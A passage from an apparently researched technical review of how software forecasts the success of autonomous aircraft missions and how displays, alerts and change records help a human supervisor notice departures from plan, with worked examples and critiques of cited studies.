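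The comparison in step 3 uses the surprise index. If p is the predicted probability distribution and e is the observation, then:

SI(e, p) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x for which p(x) < p(e)

The index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed outcome, e. It ranges from 0 (most surprising) to 1 (least surprising). For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it equals 2[1 − Φ(|e − μ|/σ)], where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

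Suppose the model predicts that aircraft 2 will reach its second waypoint at minute 20, with a standard deviation of one minute, but it arrives at minute 22.5. That is 2.5 standard deviations late, so the index is 2[1 − Φ(2.5)], or about 0.012. This is below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used in their experiment, so the arrival would trigger a new forecast. An arrival at minute 17.5 would also trigger one, because the index is the same for equally early and late arrivals. The software would not need to wait for the arrival, because it could compare the aircraft's position with the prediction at every step.

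Unlike a fixed rule, the index allows for how much variation the model predicts. In gusty weather the standard deviation might be two minutes, so the index for the same arrival would be 0.21 and the software would keep its old forecast. The drawback is that when the model's predictions are very uncertain, almost no observation will trigger a new forecast.

The trigger exists to save computing time. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a longer paper on the method, reports that a comparison took 0.003 seconds on average, while a new forecast took 46 seconds because it ran a detailed simulator ten times. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second would travel about 1.4 km while the supervisor waited for it.

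### What the confidence figure means

The confidence that the software reports is not quite a probability of success. It starts from a ratio of two "partial moments", which Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, write as:

UPM / LPM = ∫ r p(r) dr above R / ∫ r p(r) dr below R

Here r is the reward that the robot earns in a simulated run, p(r) is the distribution of rewards and R is the lowest acceptable reward, which the researchers set at zero. The ratio therefore depends on how many runs earn more or less than R and by how much.

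They then convert the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1 with the formula 2/(1 + e^(UPM/LPM)) − 1. As printed, the formula only gives values between 0 and 1, because rewards below zero make the ratio negative. A robot that failed in every simulation would score 0, which means "fair" on their scale. But the robots in the experiment reported "very bad" confidence, so the formula is probably a misprint. Anyone building on this work should test the conversion on a mission that is certain to fail.

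A simpler version shows how the measure behaves. Let U be the average time by which simulated runs beat the deadline, counting late runs as zero, and L the average time by which they miss it, counting on-time runs as zero. The score U/(U + L) runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the deadline is minute 60 and ten simulations have aircraft 2 finishing at minutes 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 62 and 65. Eight meet the deadline. The margins total 52 minutes and the overruns 7, so the score is 52/59, or 0.88. If the two late runs finished at minutes 80 and 90 instead, eight runs would still meet the deadline, but the score would fall to 52/102, or 0.51.

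On the scale used in the longer paper, those scores would be "very good" and "fair". The difference is useful if a long overrun is much worse than a short one, but misleading if the supervisor reads 0.51 as a 51% chance of success. A display should therefore show the share of simulated runs that succeed, or explain what else the score includes.

Ten simulations give only a rough estimate of the mission's chance of success. If eight succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80 successes in 100 simulations, it runs from about 71% to 87%. Both intervals assume that the simulation models the mission accurately.

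### The cost of watching several quantities

The software usually watches more than one quantity. It calculates an index for each and acts on the smallest:

trigger a new forecast if min SI(sᵢ, pᵢ) ≤ δ

where sᵢ is the observed value of quantity i, pᵢ is its predicted distribution and δ is the threshold. Taking the smallest index lets one alarming reading trigger a forecast even if everything else looks normal, but it also makes false triggers more common.

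If the model is right, the index for a single continuous quantity falls below 0.05 on 5% of steps. With n independent quantities, the share of normal steps that trigger a forecast is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Quantities watched | Normal steps that trigger a new forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |

With five quantities for each of four aircraft, or 20 in total, software that checked every second would be calculating new forecasts almost all the time, and the trigger would save very little computation. Real quantities are rarely independent. A headwind, for example, affects position, speed and battery together, so the software would usually calculate new forecasts less often than this.

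Lowering the threshold to about 0.01 would bring the rate for five independent quantities back to 5%, but aircraft 2's index of 0.012 would no longer trigger a forecast. The designer has to choose between missing some delays of this size and running many unnecessary simulations.

The published algorithm reports every new forecast, but a designer could have it alert the supervisor only when the chance of success falls by a set amount. This could keep unnecessary simulations from causing false alarms, and would also limit the false alarms that come with a low base rate.

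### What the tests of the method found

In a 2023 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, a simulated robot tried to deliver cargo to one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could damage it, and dust made its movements less predictable. The robot made 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles did not move, forecasting once at the start led to as many deliveries as forecasting repeatedly, and both led to more than choosing a destination at random. When the obstacles moved without warning at step 10, forecasting repeatedly led to significantly more deliveries than the other two methods. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them.

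The longer paper tested seven thresholds. With higher thresholds, the software made forecasts more often, had smaller errors and used more computing. But the researchers measured error against the forecast that the same world model would have given if it had run continuously. The result therefore shows how much accuracy the software loses by waiting for a trigger, not how often missions succeeded when it forecast success.

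There is even less evidence from tests with people. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes ten demonstration runs with a real ground robot, in which the paper's first author played the supervisor. When someone placed a cardboard box in the robot's path, the robot stopped, its position no longer matched the prediction, and the software reported "very bad confidence". After the supervisor drove the robot around the box and handed back control, the software reported "very good confidence" and the robot reached its goal. The runs show that the parts work together, but they cannot show that the reports help, because the supervisor had helped to design them and there was no comparison without them.

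A later trial, described in *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, tested the method with 21 outside participants. They worked with a live ground robot that forecast its performance before the mission and updated the forecast during it. The trial examined whether the forecasts helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, which is similar to what a supervisor of four aircraft has to do. The project's announcement gives no results.

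### When the forecast shares the planner's errors

The main weakness of this method is that the new forecast comes from the same model that has just proved wrong. Suppose the planner's model leaves out a headwind. Aircraft 2 takes 22.5 minutes to fly a leg that should have taken 20, and the surprise index triggers a new simulation. The simulation starts from the correct time and place but still leaves out the wind, so it adds the planned 33 minutes for the rest of the route and predicts a finish at minute 55.5. If the wind slows the aircraft by the same proportion over the rest of the route, it will need about 37 minutes and finish at about minute 59.6. The supervisor would then see a margin of more than four minutes when she has almost none.

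The index would eventually detect this error, because aircraft 2 would fall behind the new forecast as well. Other errors may never cause a mismatch with the forecast. If the software wrongly assumes that the camera can spot a boat through haze, it will count hazy areas as searched. The coverage figures will then match the prediction exactly, and confidence will stay high. If the planner uses the same model, it will also have chosen a plan that looks good under that mistaken assumption.

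Most of the published tests were favourable to the method in this respect. In the delivery experiment, the world model used the same rules of movement as the simulated world and lacked only the new obstacles. In the tests with a real robot, the obstacles carried printed tags that its camera could read. According to the longer paper, a robot may fail to recognise an obstacle, and the supervisor could fill gaps in the model. In the search, she might enter the headwind if the interface shows that the forecast assumes still air.

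### Checking assumptions against past runs

The software can compare the planner's model with records of earlier missions. Cao and colleagues use such records in assumption-alignment tracking, which starts from the assumptions designers make when they write a robot's decision-making software. In their navigation study, these assumptions were that camera images were up to date and had little noise (mapping software), that nothing else moved (path planner), and that the robot drove straight (controller).

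The designers write small tests, called alignment checkers, for as many of these assumptions as they can. Each one checks a single assumption throughout the mission. The designers also write progress checkers, which measure, for example, average speed and the share of the distance covered. Progress checkers can detect problems that none of the listed assumptions cover.

The software then estimates the total time the task will take:

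estimated total time = t + C × η

Here t is the time used so far, and C is the planner's estimate of the remaining time if all its assumptions hold. The correction factor η comes from past runs. The software finds earlier moments when the checkers gave similar readings and, for each one, divides the time the robot took to finish from that point by the time its planner had estimated. More similar moments get more weight. Cao and colleagues find these moments with k-nearest neighbours, which measures similarity by the distance between sets of checker readings.

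For aircraft 2 at minute 22.5, with 33 minutes of planned searching left, four invented past runs might give these results.

| Past run | Weight | η | Estimated finish (minute) | Meets the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 55.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 58.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 62.1 | No |
| D | 0.1 | 1.4 | 68.7 | No |

The chance of success is the combined weight of the runs that meet the norm, which here is 70%. If the supervisor could extend the search to minute 65, the chance would rise to 90%. The forecast can account for the headwind even though the planner's model doesn't, as long as past runs included similar winds.

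### Three case studies

Cao and colleagues tested the method on the simulated robot looking for its charger, a second simulated robot in a grid maze and a real robot arm arranging blocks. They interfered with the cameras, wheels or maps. They trained the software on some runs and tested it on others. For the arm, they used 30 runs for training and 30 for testing.

In the navigation study, runs with more violated assumptions took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three studies, by halfway through the allowed time, the software distinguished well between runs that would succeed and those that would fail. It did so much earlier in the navigation and block studies because an overhead camera showed the whole scene, whereas the robot in the grid maze could sense only the squares next to it. Early in a mission, alignment checkers were more useful than progress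 checkers, because a noisy camera violates an assumption immediately but takes time to make a robot late.

The researchers also changed conditions partway through six further runs. Four of them show where each type of checker fails.

| Change | Forecast from alignment checkers | Forecast from progress checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera becomes noisy at 60 seconds | Falls at once | Falls slowly |
| Wheels suffer severe damage at 60 seconds | Predicts success long after the damage | Predicts success long after the damage |
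| New walls appear in the grid maze at move 15 | Falls briefly, recovers, and responds to repeated collisions only at move 36 | Falls sharply once the collisions begin at about move 29 |
| A person keeps moving blocks out of the arm's reach for 60 seconds | Predicts success throughout | Predicts failure within 30 to 40 seconds, then recovers slowly |

The wheel damage made the robot drive in circles. The software detected the violated assumption but had no past run with damage that severe, so it drew on milder cases and kept predicting success. In the block study, the checker that should have noticed objects moving didn't work properly. Using both types of checker generally gave a better forecast than using either alone, but it did not solve the wheel problem. These were single runs, so they show how forecasts can fail but not how often they do.

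The method also takes a lot of work. The navigation robot's decision-making software took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Designers need to know the assumptions inside every component, which is difficult with software they have bought or with a planner that learned its behaviour from data.

The method covers a single robot, so applying it to four aircraft would raise two further problems. First, it requires a quantity that adds up over time, as minutes do, but the area searched doesn't simply add up if two aircraft cover the same strip. Second, the software can multiply the aircraft's separate forecasts only if their chances of finishing are independent. If they are, and each aircraft has a 90% chance, the chance that all four finish is 66%. But they may not be independent, because the same headwind may delay all four aircraft.

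### Assessing the assessment

A forecast can rank missions correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. If every mission that succeeds gets a forecast of 60% and every mission that fails gets 55%, the ranking is perfect but the probabilities are nearly useless to a supervisor. Researchers therefore measure both discriminability and calibration error. Discriminability is the chance that a successful mission gets a higher forecast than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and how often missions with that forecast succeed.

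Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, found that the original forecasts for the robot arm had a calibration error of 24.4%, meaning that the stated chance of success was wrong by about 24 percentage points on average. They trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's prediction of success or failure was correct, based on how closely past runs resembled the current one, how decisive the first forecast was, how much of the predicted total time had passed and how much of the task was complete.

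| Model | Navigation: discriminability | Navigation: calibration error | Blocks: discriminability | Blocks: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| Original forecast with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

Calibration improved greatly, but on the navigation task a standard statistical correction reduced the error just as much, so a designer could try that first. The discriminability figures are harder to compare because the original forecast separates successes from failures, while the second model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

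The researchers left open how to combine the two models. For a mission that can only succeed or fail, the supervisor needs one number, the chance of success. If the first model predicts success and the second gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the chance of success is 60%. If the first predicts failure and the second gives that prediction an 80% chance of being right, the chance of success is 20%.

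The second model might have helped with the wheel damage, since it takes into account whether similar past runs exist. But it also learns from past runs, and both tasks came from the earlier studies, so its calibration on an entirely new kind of failure is unknown.

### How people use a forecast

The most detailed human experiment concerns reports given before a task. Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abandon the task, and they could switch between the two driving modes at any time. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself, and hitting a crater ended the task. Participants began each task with five bonus points. They lost all five for failing, three for abandoning the task, and a tenth of a point for each manual move.

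Every participant did some tasks with no report and some with a statement of the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". The software based this statement on 100 simulations of the task for one group and picked it at random for the other. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that drove well and others one that made random moves about half the time.

Informed reports led to significantly fewer failures than no report. The researchers call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their test statistic and sample size imply a value nearer 0.15, which is small. People also abandoned more tasks when they had a report, so not every avoided failure became a success. That may still be a good result if losing the robot is worse than abandoning the mission.

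Participants drove more themselves when the report was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "fair" or better, and they tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. An overly optimistic forecast can therefore cause the over-reliance that an accurate one can prevent. Judging by the paper's description of the set-up, even some informed reports were probably too optimistic, because the simulations used the good driving policy while some of the robots drove badly. A planner's model that leaves out the wind has the same weakness.

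The reports did not significantly increase participants' stated trust, but good driving by the robot increased it by a large amount. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), another online navigation study, found increased trust, better performance and better choices about when to let the robot drive. The same three researchers carried out both studies on similar tasks, so the second provides only weak independent confirmation. The first study used short tasks and a report that never changed, and the researchers warn that such a report could quickly become out of date on a longer mission.

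A low forecast helps only if the supervisor has a better option. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of 27 people supervising an exploring robot, found that in some scenarios novices who intervened did worse than the robot did on its own. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices were about as confident as experts (averaging 7.0 and 6.8), while people with intermediate experience averaged 4.2. A planner's self-assessment estimates its own chance of success, but not the supervisor's chance if she takes over. If the planner has a 40% chance of finishing the search and she would have a 30% chance by steering the aircraft herself, she should leave it alone or look for a third option.

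## Showing a departure on the display

A forecast that aircraft 2 will barely finish on time is useful only if the supervisor sees it, and she may be busy with another aircraft when the forecast changes. Designers can show her a departure on a map, on a timeline, in a summary of the mission's health, through an alert or in a record of changes. Each format shows only some of the four kinds of trouble: a mission off its plan, a mission going badly while it follows the plan, a failed assumption, and a plan the planner has changed.

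### Planned and actual position on a map

A map that shows each aircraft's position and planned route lets the supervisor compare the two directly, but only if the line on the map is the route the aircraft will really take. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) describes a US Army screen for supervising robotic combat vehicles that drew only a connection between start and destination. On such a screen, a vehicle driving round a city block as planned would look off course, and the supervisor might not be able to tell it from one that had taken a wrong turn.

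The Army wanted its crews to understand a robotic vehicle's actions, intentions, goals and reasoning at least 25% better. Toward that target, Perelman and colleagues built two additions to the screen. The Transparent Route Planner draws the full route, and the Comparator Display plots how a route scores on criteria such as fuel use, radio signal and avoidance of possible roadside bombs. Ten civilian employees of the Army's research laboratory tested both on a desktop computer.

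The researchers tested the route planner by asking participants to draw the route they expected the vehicle to take, then measuring the area between the drawn route and the real one in cells three metres square. The average error was 6,866 cells with the old screen and 1,195 with the new one, a drop of 83%. The researchers report a 319% improvement, which doesn't follow from those averages. The new screen displayed the exact route, so participants only had to copy it, and the result mainly shows how little the old screen revealed.

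The test of the Comparator Display was harder. Participants looked at a route and chose whether the planner had taken into account ease of movement, signal jammers, possible bombs or all of these. They did 15.89% better on average with the display, short of the 25% target, and nine of the ten improved. Everyone completed 44 trials without the display before repeating the same 44 with it, so practice may explain part of the gain. Neither test included a vehicle that left its route. The Army's figures measure how well people understood a plan, which a supervisor must do to recognise a departure, but they don't show that she would notice one.

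*Adding higher-order situation awareness components to a platoon commander's battle management system* (Ekkelenkamp, 2021) describes a prototype for the large smartphone that the Dutch defence ministry provides to platoon commanders. The software checks whether the platoon's sections divert from their plan. It also predicts the risk of friendly fire and the likely locations of improvised bombs, and monitors whether a section is approaching one. Users considered these functions useful and said that they could understand the current situation at a glance and see what it meant for the rest of the mission. These opinions don't show whether a commander would notice a straying section any sooner with the prototype.

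Maps show sideways departures from a route much better than delays. At minute 22.5, aircraft 2 is late reaching its second waypoint, but it is exactly on its route, so its symbol looks normal. A designer can add a faint second symbol where the aircraft should be at that moment according to the plan. If the planned speed is 30 metres a second, the faint symbol is 4.5 km further along the route, and the supervisor can see the delay as a gap between the two symbols.

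The other kinds of trouble need more layers on the map. Haze can halve the cameras' coverage while every aircraft stays on its planned route, so the map would have to shade the ground the cameras have searched. A report that the missing boat has drifted elsewhere shows up only if the map also marks where the boat is likely to be. A change of plan can go unseen, because a map that redraws the routes shows every aircraft on course. The map should keep the approved route as a faint line until the supervisor has acknowledged the new one.

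### Planned and actual times on a timeline

Lateness is easier to see on a timeline. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had people supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft, each with a list of targets and deadlines. A horizontal bar for each aircraft covered the next 15 minutes. A coloured block marked the period in which the aircraft had to strike its target, and a black mark showed when it would arrive. A mark to the right of the block meant the aircraft would be too late, which the operator could see without comparing numbers.

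The blocks came from the tasking order and the arrival marks from the aircraft's current route. If a new route made an aircraft late, the display would show it at once, because the deadline stayed where it was. But operators in the simulation could request a postponement, and if they got it, the block moved and the aircraft was no longer late. A planner that can adjust its own times could remove every sign of lateness in the same way, so a timeline for an AI-planned mission should keep the approved time visible as an outline.

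The timeline was one of four versions of the display that Mitchell and colleagues compared.

| Version | What it gave the operator | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Deadlines and arrival times as text | Aircraft waited about as long for commands as with the plain timeline |
| Timeline | The same information as bars and marks | No significant advantage over the table in overall score |
| Timeline with workload forecast | Warnings of busy periods ahead, with suggested postponements | Worst performance |
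| Timeline with automatic firing | The software armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds | Best on several measures, but more friendly targets destroyed by mistake |

The researchers had expected the timeline to work better than the table. Twelve people took part, three for each version, so the experiment could have detected only very large differences. It does not show that timelines are useless, but a claim that they help would need other evidence.

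The workload forecast overwhelmed operators, which the researchers had not foreseen. Operators who saw the busy periods highlighted tried to rearrange the whole schedule for all four aircraft when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. A display that shows a supervisor every possible problem up to minute 60 could have the same effect.

Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long aircraft waited for attention and why. All the operators had a map, status panels and message windows. Even so, 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one arose because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed something. Waiting while the operator dealt with another aircraft accounted for only 5% and 11% respectively. The differences between the four versions in the waiting caused by failing to notice were not statistically significant overall.

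For the search, a timeline would show aircraft 2's arrival at minute 22.5 against the planned minute 20 and its expected finish against the deadline at minute 60. It would not show the haze or that the boat was elsewhere.

### A summary of mission health with detail on request

Pilots who are flying their own aircraft can't also study a map and four timelines. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display that the German Aerospace Center has designed for fighter pilots who will supervise several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. The researchers worked with military pilots to sort everything that describes a mission plan into an "abstraction hierarchy", a tree that runs from the purpose of the mission down to physical parts.

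| Level | Content | When the pilot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the mission | Always |
| 2 | Compliance with the mission's objectives, and risk | Always |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and use of resources; risk to the pilot's aircraft, the uncrewed aircraft and friendly forces; risk of a mishap | Always, as icons |
| 4 | Functions such as flight or weapon performance | On request |
| 5 | Parts such as engines and hydraulics | On request |

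Light grey icons mean that all is well, yellow icons mark a moderate deviation and red icons a significant one. The summary sits beside a large map of the aircraft's intended routes. When the pilot clicks on an icon, a third panel opens with the details. The timing icon, for example, shows a timeline of every uncrewed aircraft's tasks.

In the designers' example, eight uncrewed aircraft are to strike an airfield when a missile system appears near the runway. The icons for tasking and for risk to the uncrewed aircraft turn red, the expected success falls, and the planner offers two alternative plans. The display puts their scores next to those of the current plan and draws both on the map. Because the pilot chooses between them, she knows the plan has changed.

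A summary of this kind can reveal a mission that is going badly while it follows its plan if one of the icons depends on results, such as ground covered per hour in the search. The summary reveals a failed assumption only if the software tracks that assumption and includes it in a score. Otherwise, the boat can be outside all three search areas while every icon stays grey. This is worse than having no summary, because the grey icons indicate that all is well.

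Combining scores can hide trouble as well. In one of the designers' examples, compliance with the objectives is 60%, risk is 80% and expected success, the top figure, is 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe expected success as the sum of the two figures below it but give no formula. One rule that fits the numbers is to subtract the risk from 100%, which leaves 20%, and average that with the 60%. Under that rule, a mission whose aircraft never left the ground, achieving nothing at no risk, would score 50%, better than the mission in the example. The top figure also looks like a probability, and a supervisor would probably read it as one. A designer could keep the combined score from hiding trouble by having the worst component set the colour of the top bar.

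The design has a better record in its original use, monitoring the technical state of drones. In several simulation studies with airline and drone pilots, participants identified abnormal states accurately and rated the displays clear and well organised. The evidence for the mission version comes from a workshop with German Air Force pilots, which Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026) report in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*. The pilots liked the layout, and the bars and icons made sense to them. They found the breakdown of risk too detailed, wanted more information on the map, and disliked the text-based task schedule, preferring a schematic, map-based one. These opinions are useful for the next version of the display, but they don't show whether a pilot would notice an icon turning red during a turn at low level.

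### Showing the limits within which the mission can succeed

Ernst and colleagues say their display blends two older approaches. A "dark" display shows only deviations from normal. Ecological interface design, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed around 1990, keeps all levels of the hierarchy in view. It starts from the constraints of the work, such as how much fuel there is and how fast an aircraft can fly, and draws them so the operator can see how close the system is to a limit. She can then deal with situations that no alert or procedure covers.

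Aircraft 2 is due at the second waypoint at minute 20. It has 33 minutes of searching left after the waypoint, so in still air it can arrive as late as minute 27 and still finish by minute 60. An ecological display would draw minute 27 as a boundary and show the aircraft's expected arrival time moving towards it.

The boundary can move too. If the headwind persists, the remaining 33 minutes of work will take about 37.1, and the latest safe arrival is:

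60 − 37.1 = minute 22.9

Aircraft 2 arrived at minute 22.5, so its margin is less than half a minute. With the still-air boundary, the margin would be four and a half minutes. A supervisor watching a timetable sees an aircraft that is 2.5 minutes late in both cases.

The same method works for ground covered. If aircraft 2 can search at most 0.3 square kilometres a minute, the least it can have searched at minute t and still reach its target of 16 by minute 60 is:

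16 − 0.3 × (60 − t)

At minute 22.5 this comes to 4.75 square kilometres. A display could shade everything below this boundary, and haze would then appear as a curve falling towards the shaded region even while the aircraft stayed exactly on schedule. A boundary can also reveal a failed assumption, as it does with the wind, but only if the assumption is one of the quantities in the calculation. If the planner reassigns some of aircraft 2's ground to aircraft 3, the boundary moves, and the supervisor may see a larger margin without learning why.

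*Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) reviews some of the evidence. In the petrochemical industry, operators with an ecological display scored better and diagnosed faults better than those with the existing display. Researchers have also built RAPTOR, an ecological interface for army command that shows information such as ammunition, weapons and vehicle speed in the picture of each unit. Good results from refineries may not carry over to military missions, because physics and chemistry fix many of the limits in a refinery, while the limits of a mission depend partly on an enemy and on what the commander is willing to risk.

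### Drawing the uncertainty

Boundaries and arrival times are estimates, but drawing them as thin lines makes them look exact. In the MIT timeline, the arrival mark was the same black rectangle whether the estimate was accurate to within five seconds or five minutes. If aircraft 2's mark is just left of minute 60, a supervisor may conclude that it will finish on time, although the chance forecast from past missions was only 70%.

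The designer can replace the mark with a bar that covers most of the forecast finishing times, here from about minute 55 to minute 62. Another option is to draw ten dots, each standing for a tenth of the forecast, with seven before the deadline and three after it. The dots take up more room, but the supervisor can count them to see the chance of being late, and their positions show how late the aircraft might be.

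The display also needs to show when a position is uncertain. If aircraft 3 last reported its position 40 seconds ago and flies at 30 metres a second, it could be anywhere within 1.2 km of that position. The map can show this range as a circle that grows until the next report. Hatching can distinguish ground whose status is unknown from ground the aircraft have searched.

None of these drawings can reflect anything the model leaves out, such as the headwind, so the display should list the model's main assumptions next to the bar or, failing that, one click away.

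### Graded alert priorities

The displays described so far help only if the supervisor is looking at the right part of the screen. With many aircraft to follow, she needs alerts to direct her there, ranked by importance. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a ground station built by NASA researchers at which one person follows up to 30 airliners. Red alerts need immediate attention, amber ones can wait, and green ones are only advisory. The map shows the aircraft in the same colours.

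The station separately marks whether the operator has to act or someone else, such as the pilot on board, is responsible. This also matters in the search. If the planner is already rerouting aircraft 2 around a storm, the supervisor may want to know, but she doesn't have to act.

An alert appears when an aircraft leaves its planned path or fails to follow an air traffic control clearance, and when there is bad weather on the route, a closed airport or a fault on board. Another alert appears when a pilot has not acknowledged a cockpit warning, which catches a departure that the software detected but the pilot did not notice. The alerts therefore cover departures from the plan and some failed assumptions, such as good weather at the destination. They do not cover a general decline in which each aircraft stays just inside its thresholds, and a planner's own changes would not trigger an alert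 unless someone wrote a rule for them.

Four airline dispatchers and two airline pilots tried the station in two 50-minute scenarios, one with added features and one without. The features included electronic checklists and a table of the factors behind each airport that the software recommended for a diverted flight. All six participants preferred the version with the features. On a scale where 9 meant the strongest preference for that version, their ratings averaged 8.67 for keeping up with important issues and 8.33 for efficiency.

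In the same trial, however, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that participants took 59% longer to make each change of flight plan with the added features, at 101.2 seconds compared with 63.7 without them (*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*). Participants still rated their workload lower with the features. They spent much of the extra time looking at the recommendation display, which they viewed for 53.6 seconds instead of 27.5. They may have made better choices as a result, but Strybel and colleagues left that question open. People can rate a display as more efficient while working more slowly with it, which is a good reason not to accept the German and Dutch users' approval as evidence of performance.

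NASA did not include the graded alerts among the features it compared, so the trial shows little about whether three priority levels work better than one. Participants found spoken alerts useful, rating them 7.17 out of 9, although the alerts sometimes played while the operator and pilot were speaking.

Designers also use the same colours to mean different things. Red means "act now" at NASA's station and "significant deviation" on the German display, and on the MIT timeline it marked the period in which an aircraft should fire. A supervisor who moves between systems could easily misread red. None of these colours shows how likely the alert is to be true.

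### How people respond to imperfect alerts

Experimenters who study unreliable alerts distinguish two responses. Compliance is acting when an alert comes, and reliance, in this narrower sense, is assuming that all is well when no alert comes. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing, and missed departures to reduce reliance, so people would go back to checking the raw information themselves and have less time for other work.

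In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested how misses and false alarms affect compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting the system when it is silent). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of automatic alerts. Misses affected only reliance, as expected. False alarms affected both and hurt overall performance more than misses did. A supervisor who has had many false reports of late aircraft may therefore respond more slowly to alerts and trust the monitor's silence less, even if it has never missed a departure.

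Alerts can be worth having even when they are sometimes wrong. Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) and estimated that an aid has to be right about 70% of the time to be better than no aid. That figure is an average over different tasks, and it counts correct silence as well as correct alerts, so a designer can't use it to decide how many false alerts are tolerable. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example was right on about 95% of its checks, yet only 28% of its alerts were true.

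Experienced people may also be more tolerant of false alerts than students are. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined records of several hundred alerts at American control centres. Nearly half were false, but they found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or answered them more slowly. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and often know of a conflict before the alert sounds. A supervisor who depends on the alert to find out about aircraft 2 lacks that advance knowledge, so the laboratory results may describe her better.

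An alert can also show how likely it is to be true. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that did this with colour or synthetic speech. Participants did a tracking task and also judged whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The alarms could improve how participants divided their attention between the two tasks, without necessarily requiring more attention.

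Grading might help because a graded monitor can use a low and a high alert threshold at once. In the base-rate example, the designer had to choose between a low threshold, which caught more of the 20 real departures, and a high one, which raised far fewer false alarms.

| Alert | Number of alerts | Real departures among them | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grade | 68 | 19 | 28% |
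| "Likely departure" | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| "Possible departure" | 42 | 3 | 7% |

The monitor detects the same departures as before, but the supervisor now knows which 26 alerts deserve a prompt response. However, she may stop looking at the "possible" alerts altogether and miss three of the 20 real departures. Likelihood is also separate from urgency. A 7% chance that aircraft 2 is about to hit aircraft 3 needs immediate attention, while the same chance that it is a minute late can wait.

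### A record of changes for someone returning from another task

Alerts come and go while the supervisor is busy elsewhere, so when she returns, she needs to know what is different now. The MIT display had two scrolling windows, one for messages from people and one for messages from the aircraft, with emergencies in red and routine reports in plain type. These logs are complete, but someone who has been away for eight minutes has to read everything and work out which messages still matter.

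A shorter record would compare the situation when the supervisor turned away with the situation now. Suppose she turned away at minute 14. If aircraft 3 strayed 200 m from its route at minute 16 and returned at minute 17, the record can leave that out. If aircraft 2 fell behind and is still behind, the record should include that, along with any change to the plan. The most serious item should come first, regardless of when it happened.

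The software needs a way to detect when the supervisor stopped paying attention, such as her last click or a button she presses when she leaves. NASA's trial used a camera on each display to measure where participants were looking. A working system could do the same, but people can look at a symbol without taking it in. It is safer to keep each item on the display until she acknowledges it.

This format is the best at showing that the planner has changed a plan, because it can store the version the supervisor approved and list the differences. It would be useful even where the planner only proposes plans. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues envisage separate planning systems at each level of command that pass tasks and constraints to one another, so a pilot's tasks could change because someone else accepted a new plan.

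A record contains only changes. If haze had already cut the search rate before minute 14 and nothing has improved since, the record has no entry for it, and a supervisor who reads "no changes" may think there are no problems. The record therefore has to appear next to a summary of the present state.

### The screen for aircraft 2 at minute 22.5

Suppose the supervisor has been dealing with a faulty camera on aircraft 4 since minute 14 and looks back at the main screen at minute 22.5. Aircraft 2 has just reached its second waypoint, and the planner has not changed the plan. The display could reasonably be arranged as follows.

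| When it appears | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| First | An amber alert: aircraft 2 reached its waypoint 2.5 minutes late, is likely to finish between minutes 55 and 62, and has a 7 in 10 chance of meeting the deadline at minute 60 |
| First | On the map, a faint symbol 4.5 km ahead of aircraft 2, where the plan has it now |
| On request | The headwind, and the planner's own forecast of minute 55.5, with a note that it assumes still air |
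| On request | Ground searched so far, against the least that can still lead to success |
| On request | What aircraft 3 would have to give up in order to help |
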